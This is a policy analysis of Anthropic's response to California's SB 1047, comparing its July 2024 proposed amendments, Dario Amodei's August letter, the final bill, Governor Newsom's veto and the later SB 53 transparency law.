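Anthropic agreed with much of the reasoning behind SB 1047. It saw a strong likelihood that AI models would soon be capable of catastrophic harm, and was more confident about the danger than Clark had been in his essay. It did not think private companies had adequate incentives to manage the risk. It also endorsed what it called the bill's "safety core": frontier developers should have safety plans, be honest with the public about them, and have a reason to make them work.

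Anthropic had three objections to the rest of the bill. The first was to pre-harm enforcement, the state's power to penalise a developer before any harm had occurred. Anthropic said this might suit a mature industry, but that best practices in AI safety were still a matter of original research, so the state could easily enforce the wrong ones. It cited its own Responsible Scaling Policy, in which staff had found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch.

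Anthropic also objected to the Frontier Model Division, arguing that the agency would have a broad, vague mandate and no experience building frontier models, and that its political agenda might hurt startups and independent developers. Finally, the company thought some provisions had little to do with catastrophes, including one that required developers and cloud companies to publish uniform prices.

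Its alternative was deterrence, and it had three parts:

1. Companies training models that cost more than $100 million must write and publish a safety plan, but the state does not decide what goes in it.
2. Before any harm, the state mainly enforces honesty. It can act if a company fails to publish or follow its plan, or lies about it.
3. If a catastrophe happens and a weakness in the plan materially contributed to it, the company shares liability, even if someone else carried out the attack.

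Anthropic explained the third part by comparing AI developers with laptop manufacturers. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, courts rightly do not blame the manufacturer, which had no realistic way to prevent it. But a developer can train an AI model to refuse to help, so the developer should have a duty to look for catastrophic uses and take reasonable steps against them. This is a good argument for liability, and many of the bill's opponents would have rejected it.

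The main amendments followed from this approach:

| Subject | July bill | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the safety plan | Must give "reasonable assurance" and include tests that outsiders can repeat | Up to the company |
| Lawsuits before harm | For any violation | For a missing or ignored plan, false statements, or an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Frontier Model Division | Created | Removed; an existing agency could raise the threshold for covered models |
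| Reporting a safety incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for reporting violations or an unreasonable risk of critical harm, including for contractors | Direct employees only, on false statements or failure to follow the plan |
| Deleting a dangerous model | Possible by court order | Replaced by "full securing": delete all but a few highly protected copies |
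| Cloud companies | Must check who their largest customers are | Removed, as a duplicate of federal rules |

Anthropic defended the 15 days by saying that a 72-hour deadline would probably distract the people dealing with an incident. That concern is reasonable for a full report, but a short first notice followed by a longer one would also have addressed it. The whistleblower change is harder to justify. The July bill protected an employee who warned the Attorney General about a dangerous model even if the company had broken no law. When companies write their own plans, a developer could follow its plan perfectly and still have a dangerous model, which is when such a warning would be most useful.

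The letter and Clark's essay both express distrust of new agencies and of rules based on uncertain forecasts. The letter offers much less on his favourite proposal, government measurement. Anthropic wanted companies to publish their plans, but did not suggest that California should measure anything itself.

### One catastrophe under both versions

Suppose a developer spends $200 million on computing power to train a covered model. The developer's safety plan includes testing whether the model can help with cyberattacks, but the testers never give it access to hacking software. A criminal group later gives it that access, and the model provides precise instructions for an attack on a power grid that causes $900 million in damage.

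Under the July bill, the developer would already have been breaking the law before the attack. Its plan had to describe how the tests dealt with later modifications, which the bill defined to include giving a model new tools. The Frontier Model Division would have had a copy of the plan. If anyone there had noticed the gap, the Attorney General could have sued for up to $20 million, although a court could not have shut the model down without an imminent threat. The developer would have had 72 hours to report the attack after learning of it. The Attorney General could then have sought damages, including punitive damages, and an order to shut down or delete the model.

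Under Anthropic's proposal, the developer has broken no law before the attack if it published the plan, followed it and described it honestly. Outsiders might notice that the public version lacks the test, but the state cannot penalise the developer for leaving it out. After the attack, a court considers the quality of the plan when deciding whether the developer took reasonable care. If the court holds the developer responsible for 40% of the damage, the developer owes $360 million.

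That is 18 times the maximum first fine, so liability can be the stronger incentive. But the company must multiply the liability by the chance of an attack. If it puts that chance at 2%, the expected cost is only $7.2 million.

The July bill also had both kinds of pressure, because it already allowed damages after a disaster. It required the Frontier Model Division to draft jury instructions that took account of how a developer's plan compared with those of similar companies. Anthropic's clause would have been firmer, because it put a similar idea directly into the law, while courts could decline to use the draft instructions. Overall, though, Anthropic's proposal removed much more enforcement than it added.

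### Does deterrence work for catastrophes?

The most serious problem with relying on liability is that a company cannot pay more than it has. One critic on LessWrong imagined a developer with $5 billion whose model contributes to a $400 billion catastrophe. If the chance of this is 1%, the expected harm to society is $4 billion, but the developer's expected loss is at most $50 million. It would have no financial reason to spend $100 million on a safeguard that removed the risk entirely. Lawmakers could require insurance, so that developers paid in advance, through premiums, for some of the harm they could not cover themselves, but Anthropic did not propose this.

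Liability also does nothing for people who have already died, and a bad enough catastrophe might leave no working courts. In a longer critique on the same forum, one writer argued that the power to sue over an inadequate plan was the bill's main way of preventing harm, and asked who would judge the plans under Anthropic's system. Judges and juries are less likely than an agency to fall under the industry's influence, but they are not experts on AI.

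The July bill was not a complete answer either. A $20 million fine would not persuade the same developer to spend $100 million, and the Attorney General would have had to prove that a plan fell short of a standard nobody had clearly defined. The longer critique expressed uncertainty about whether the bill was good overall, and suggested that Anthropic's changes would make it matter less in either direction.

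Anthropic described safety plans as "wet clay" and feared that a detailed law would lock the industry into poor practices. This was its best argument, and its own experience gives it some support. Within months, the company had dropped fixed tests and a testing schedule that it no longer thought worked. A law that required developers to specify tests and passing results before training could have slowed such corrections.

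But the bill required developers to review their protocols every year and allowed them to make revisions. Developers could also do more than the guidance recommended, so poor advice from the state would mostly have wasted their time without preventing useful safety work. Anthropic was right that the state did not yet know what the best plan looked like, but a very bad plan is easier to recognise. A narrower amendment could have relaxed the testing requirements and kept the Attorney General's power to sue over a plainly inadequate plan.

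### The charge of a "cynical procedural move"

On 5 August, Samuel (2024) criticised Anthropic for trying to weaken the bill in a Vox article, *It's practically impossible to run a big AI company ethically*. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told her that blocking enforcement until after a catastrophe was like banning the US drug regulator from requiring clinical trials. Samuel also quoted Clark's remark from a year earlier that "the incentives of corporations are horrendously warped, including ours".

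The drug comparison makes the July bill sound stricter than it was. Drug companies need approval before they can sell a new medicine, whereas SB 1047 would have let developers test their own models and decide whether to release them. Anthropic had already answered the general point in its letter, which said that enforcement before harm makes sense once an industry knows what good practice is. Clark's remark is more awkward for the company, because letting developers choose their own safeguards relies heavily on their incentives.

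Tegmark also accused Anthropic of "a cynical procedural move". He said its amendments touched on the responsibilities of every committee in the legislature, which would give each of them another chance to kill the bill. The amendments did range widely, from labour law to military use of AI, but most of them removed or narrowed existing provisions, and Anthropic gave a policy reason for nearly all of them. If Anthropic was trying to kill the bill in committee, it failed. The Appropriations Committee adopted many of the changes, leaving what Anthropic called a bill halfway between its version and the original, and the legislature passed it. This doesn't settle what Anthropic intended in July, but the text of the letter is much better evidence that it wanted to weaken the bill than that it wanted to kill it.

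A defender of Anthropic later argued online that the company had tried to replace a strong bill that could not become law with a weaker one that could. Sceptics asked how Anthropic could have known this, and why it had not at least said that the stronger version was better. The July bill had passed the Senate almost unanimously, so the real obstacle was probably Newsom. He later vetoed even the weaker version, so he is unlikely to have signed the original. But in July Anthropic had argued that deterrence was the better policy, and had not presented its changes as a political compromise.

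## The August letter, Newsom's veto and the laws that followed

The Assembly Appropriations Committee passed SB 1047 on 15 August 2024, with amendments proposed by the bill's author, Scott Wiener. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*, Wiener was responding to several interested parties, including Anthropic. (The Center was not neutral, since its lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill.)

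The table compares the main requests Anthropic (2024) made in July with the version of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) that both houses passed at the end of August.

| Anthropic's request | Outcome | The final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Consider the quality of a safety plan when judging whether a developer took reasonable care | Adopted | Quality is one of four factors for a court to weigh |
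| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Adopted | The existing Government Operations Agency takes over its guidance, overseen by a nine-member board |
| Drop the rules on uniform prices and the penalty of perjury | Adopted | Neither remains |
| Limit enforcement before any harm | Partly adopted | Fines require harm or an imminent threat, but the state can seek court orders over any violation |
| Let companies decide what goes in their plans | Partly adopted | "Reasonable care" replaces "reasonable assurance", but a list of required contents remains |
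| Demand less detail about tests | Partly adopted | Developers must record repeatable tests before release, no longer before training |
| Treat a retrained model as new only above $10 million or 10% of the original's cost, whichever is greater | Partly adopted | $10 million, with no 10% rule |
| Replace deletion of a model with "full securing" | Partly adopted | Deletion is no longer a named remedy, but neither is full securing |
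| Protect only direct employees who report false statements or broken plans | Refused | Contractors keep their protection, and staff can report a dangerous model even if the company has broken no law |
| Exclude military uses and drop the catch-all category of harm | Refused | The catch-all remains, and the only exception is for conflicts with federal contracts |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | Refused | The checks remain |
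| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | Refused | 72 hours |

Anthropic called the result a halfway point, which is about right if every request counts equally, although legislators had dealt with most of the company's biggest objections. The blogger thezvi was more generous in *AI #78*, finding that the bill wholly or mostly met five of Anthropic's six major requests. The final text does not support all of his verdicts. For example, he thought legislators had largely narrowed the whistleblower rules, but the main change was that contractors could use the developer's internal reporting process instead of needing their own.

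Legislators limited fines more than Anthropic had asked. Under the final bill, a court could order a company with no safety plan to write one, but could not fine it unless that failure caused harm or created an imminent threat.

Some supporters thought the amendments had ruined the bill. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, whom thezvi quotes, complained that the state could now basically use it only after something really bad had happened. He slightly overstated the change, because the Attorney General could still ask a court to stop a violation in advance. But Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that California courts grant such orders only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. He considered this bar high but reachable.

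The final bill would have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, two years earlier than under the July version.

### Amodei's letter to Newsom

Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom on 21 August, six days after the committee vote. In the letter, Anthropic (2024) judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain of this and still found parts concerning or ambiguous.

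Amodei listed three main benefits of the bill. Companies would have to adopt safety plans and be honest about them, whereas some still had no plan and others had been vague about theirs. Developers would have a stronger reason to make their plans work, because a court would consider a plan's quality after a disaster. The prospect of liability would also push companies to invest in the science of reducing risk as well as in more powerful models. He thought the burden was probably manageable for companies like Anthropic, and that the amendments had greatly reduced the danger to innovation.

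Amodei's most detailed concern was about audits. The Government Operations Agency would issue optional advice on safety plans and binding rules for auditors, who would have to check whether a developer had complied with the whole law, including the duty to take reasonable care. An auditor might therefore treat the agency's advice as the definition of reasonable care and mark down a company that had chosen a different method. The company would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations, but it would have to publish the report and send it to the Attorney General. Amodei did not expect this to cause unnecessary enforcement, but he thought the wording left room for it.

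He also worried that the Attorney General could seek court orders before any harm had occurred. His remaining complaints were about the cloud-customer checks, the 72-hour deadline and the whistleblower rules. He considered all these burdens manageable if the state used its powers sensibly.

The rest of the letter was about regulation in general. Amodei warned that serious misuse of AI might be possible in as little as one to three years, and that Congress would probably not act in time. But methods for reducing the risk were also changing quickly, so he wanted rules that could adapt. He thought more prescriptive rules might make sense in about two to three years, once industry practices were better established.

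These two forecasts fit together badly. If misuse became possible after one year and good rules only after three, California would have to rely on incentives during the two years in between. Amodei's answer was that a good law needed three elements:

1. **Transparency.** The public and lawmakers should be able to check whether companies follow their safety plans and what their tests find.
2. **Incentives to make the plans work.** These could come from liability, from insurance rules, or from private regulators with a stake in preventing catastrophes.
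3. **Little collateral damage.** A law should impose only the burdens necessary to reduce catastrophic risk.

The second element was broader than Anthropic's July proposal, which had relied on liability, though Amodei did not work out an insurance scheme.

He blamed some of the opposition to SB 1047 on its supporters, who he thought had paid too little attention to collateral damage until very late. This explains only part of the opposition. OpenAI opposed the bill even after the August amendments. Maginative reported that the company wanted the federal government to handle AI regulation that touches national security, an objection that redrafting a state bill could not have met.

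### Whether Anthropic supported the bill

Clark shared the letter on X and wrote that it "isn't an endorsement but rather a view of the costs and benefits". He thought the bill was typical of the problems society has with safety in a fast-changing industry. He said it raised questions such as how to balance precaution with experiment, how to make leading companies safer without stifling them, and what role government bodies and auditors should play. He thought few of them had obvious answers.

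This position was milder than the one in his June essay, where he had warned that new bureaucracies tend to be permanent. But Clark did not say whether he wanted Newsom to sign the bill, and the company did not ask Newsom to sign it in its letter.

Organisations writing to the governor about a California bill usually put "Support" or "Oppose" in the subject line, which helps staff sort the letters. Anthropic had written "SUPPORT IF AMENDED" at the top of its July letter, but the subject line of its August letter read only "RE: SB 1047 (Wiener)".

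Most people nevertheless treated the letter as favourable. Fortune (2024) mentioned Anthropic in a passage on the bill's late support, just after Elon Musk, who had said California should probably pass it. After the veto, the bill's sponsors accurately cited Anthropic's view that SB 1047 was good on balance, but left out the company's uncertainty.

Anthropic is best described as having assessed the bill favourably while deliberately withholding formal support. This was consistent with its July letter, in which it had said it might or might not support a partly amended bill. The assessment still helped the bill's supporters, because a company that would have to obey the law had told the governor that compliance was feasible. An explicit request to sign would have helped more, and Anthropic could reasonably have made one, since it believed the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

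Opponents of the bill still criticized Anthropic, and one widely read post called for a boycott. The blog post *E/acc Cancel Culture?* described Anthropic's position as "half-hearted support" and quoted a warning from Garry Tan, head of the startup investor Y Combinator, that the company's customers were noticing "how decelerationist your policy people make you". The blogger agreed that customers should hold the whole company responsible, but was wary of targeting individual employees, who often disagreed with one another.

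The same blogger accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that would protect it from competitors. The evidence for this is weak. The main duties applied to models that cost over $100 million to train, so they would have fallen on Anthropic and its largest rivals and spared most startups. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill, which would be odd if it was designed to protect big AI companies. Anthropic had also spent the summer trying to reduce the bill's requirements.

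Criticism from the other side lasted longer. In 2025 an online critic accused Anthropic of lobbying hard to water the bill down, trying to kill it, and behaving better than its competitors only because of internal pressure. The defence that Anthropic had only sought a bill that could pass was a reply to this critic. The person who wrote the reply, who is not named in the surviving copy of the exchange, called the first accusation complicated and the other two false.

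The first charge is largely right. The second is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's letter, in which the company told the governor that the bill was probably worth having. The third is difficult to check. More than 120 employees of frontier AI companies backed the bill, and so did Jan Leike, a prominent safety researcher who had joined Anthropic that year. Some of Anthropic's staff therefore wanted the company to go further, but that does not show that they changed its position.

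### The votes and the veto

The Assembly passed SB 1047 48 to 16 on 28 August. The Senate, which had to vote again because the Assembly had changed the bill, approved it 30 to 9 the next day. Only one senator had voted against it in May. Opposition had grown even though the bill was now weaker, probably because many more people had lobbied against it by August. Newsom had until 30 September to decide (Crouse, 2024, *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*).

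He vetoed it on 29 September. In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and accepted that the state might have to act alone if Congress did not. But he had three objections to this bill:

- It covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security".
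- It ignored how people used a model. Strict standards would apply to a large system even when it was doing something basic, with no sensitive data or critical decisions involved.
- It was not based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

In his letter, Amodei gave a different answer to the first objection. He saw the focus on expensive models as an advantage because it largely exempted smaller companies. Newsom did identify a real gap, since the $100 million minimum would have excluded cheaper models. The obvious remedy was to cover more models, but nobody seriously expected Newsom to sign a broader bill. As thezvi pointed out, Newsom had worried only weeks earlier about the bill's "chilling effect" on the industry.

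The second objection makes sense for many harms, but not for the ones SB 1047 was about. If a company sells a powerful model for answering customer complaints, Newsom's approach would treat this as a low-risk use. But if the same model can help design a biological weapon, the danger comes from what it can do, and someone planning an attack will not register it as a high-risk use. Amodei was worried about this kind of misuse. Rules about particular uses work better for problems such as biased hiring software, where the state can identify the business and inspect what it does.

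Newsom had a stronger case when he asked for evidence, since experts disagreed about how soon AI could cause a catastrophe. But he praised the US AI Safety Institute as an example of the scientific approach he wanted, and the bill already required California's guidance and audit rules to be consistent with the institute's guidance. The safety plans and test records required by the bill would also have given the state more of the evidence he said was missing.

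Newsom and Amodei both wanted adaptable regulation, but they disagreed about whether this bill provided it. Newsom also called for "proactive guardrails" and severe, enforceable consequences for bad actors. The July version of the bill, which allowed fines before anyone was hurt, was closer to what he described than the version he vetoed.

Many of the bill's supporters thought Newsom's stated reasons were a cover for lobbying by technology investors and political donors. The veto message doesn't show whether they were right, but its first two objections are weak enough to make the suspicion understandable. Legislators did not override the veto, which would have taken two-thirds of each house. In the Assembly that meant 54 votes, six more than the bill had received.

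Campaigners listed a post by Clark among their examples of public disappointment with the veto, but its wording is unavailable.

### SB 53 and the July "safety core"

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that a group of experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, would help California develop new safeguards. The group's final report, in June 2025, favoured transparency, and Wiener drew on it for a new bill, SB 53. This time Anthropic openly endorsed the bill, on 8 September 2025. The San Francisco broadcaster KQED reported that it was the first large AI company to do so. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto.

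SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It resembles Anthropic's July 2024 proposal much more closely than SB 1047 ever did:

| Anthropic's July 2024 position | SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Developers should publish a safety plan | Yes |
| The state should not dictate its contents | Mostly: the law lists topics to cover, but companies choose their own methods |
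| The state should punish dishonesty and broken plans before any harm | Yes, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| A developer should share liability if a weak plan contributes to a catastrophe | No |
| No new regulator | Yes: incident reports go to the state's existing emergency services office |
| 15 days to report an incident | Yes, but 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
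| Narrower whistleblower protection | Partly: it covers employees who work on these risks, but they can report serious dangers as well as violations |
| No checks on cloud customers | Yes |

SB 53 therefore contains most of Anthropic's "safety core", but gives companies little incentive to make their plans effective. Amodei had warned in his August letter that, with transparency alone, companies could declare very weak safety practices and face only public disapproval. Fines do not solve this problem, because a company that publishes a weak plan and follows it has not broken its promise. The maximum fine of $1 million is also small, at most 0.2% of the revenue of a company covered by the main duties. Anthropic had endorsed a law that lacked the central element of its own 2024 proposal. Ordinary negligence law still applies after a disaster, but SB 53 does not tell courts to consider the quality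 of a company's plan.

SB 53 also treats fewer events as emergencies than SB 1047 would have. Under SB 1047, a developer would have had to report the theft of a model's weights if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The definition in a California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 includes theft only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Under this provision, a developer whose dangerous model was stolen would therefore not have to tell the state until someone was hurt. SB 53 also defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, twice the $500 million in SB 1047.

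SB 53 does add some duties. Developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and the largest must send California regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law also revives SB 1047's plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster. The Legislature gave a group of experts until 1 January 2027 to report on how to build it.

KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reflects one common view of the law. The law is weaker than either version of SB 1047, but it is in force, and it legally requires some of what Anthropic and its competitors had previously done voluntarily. It did not include SB 1047's independent audits. California passed separate laws on AI auditing in 2026.
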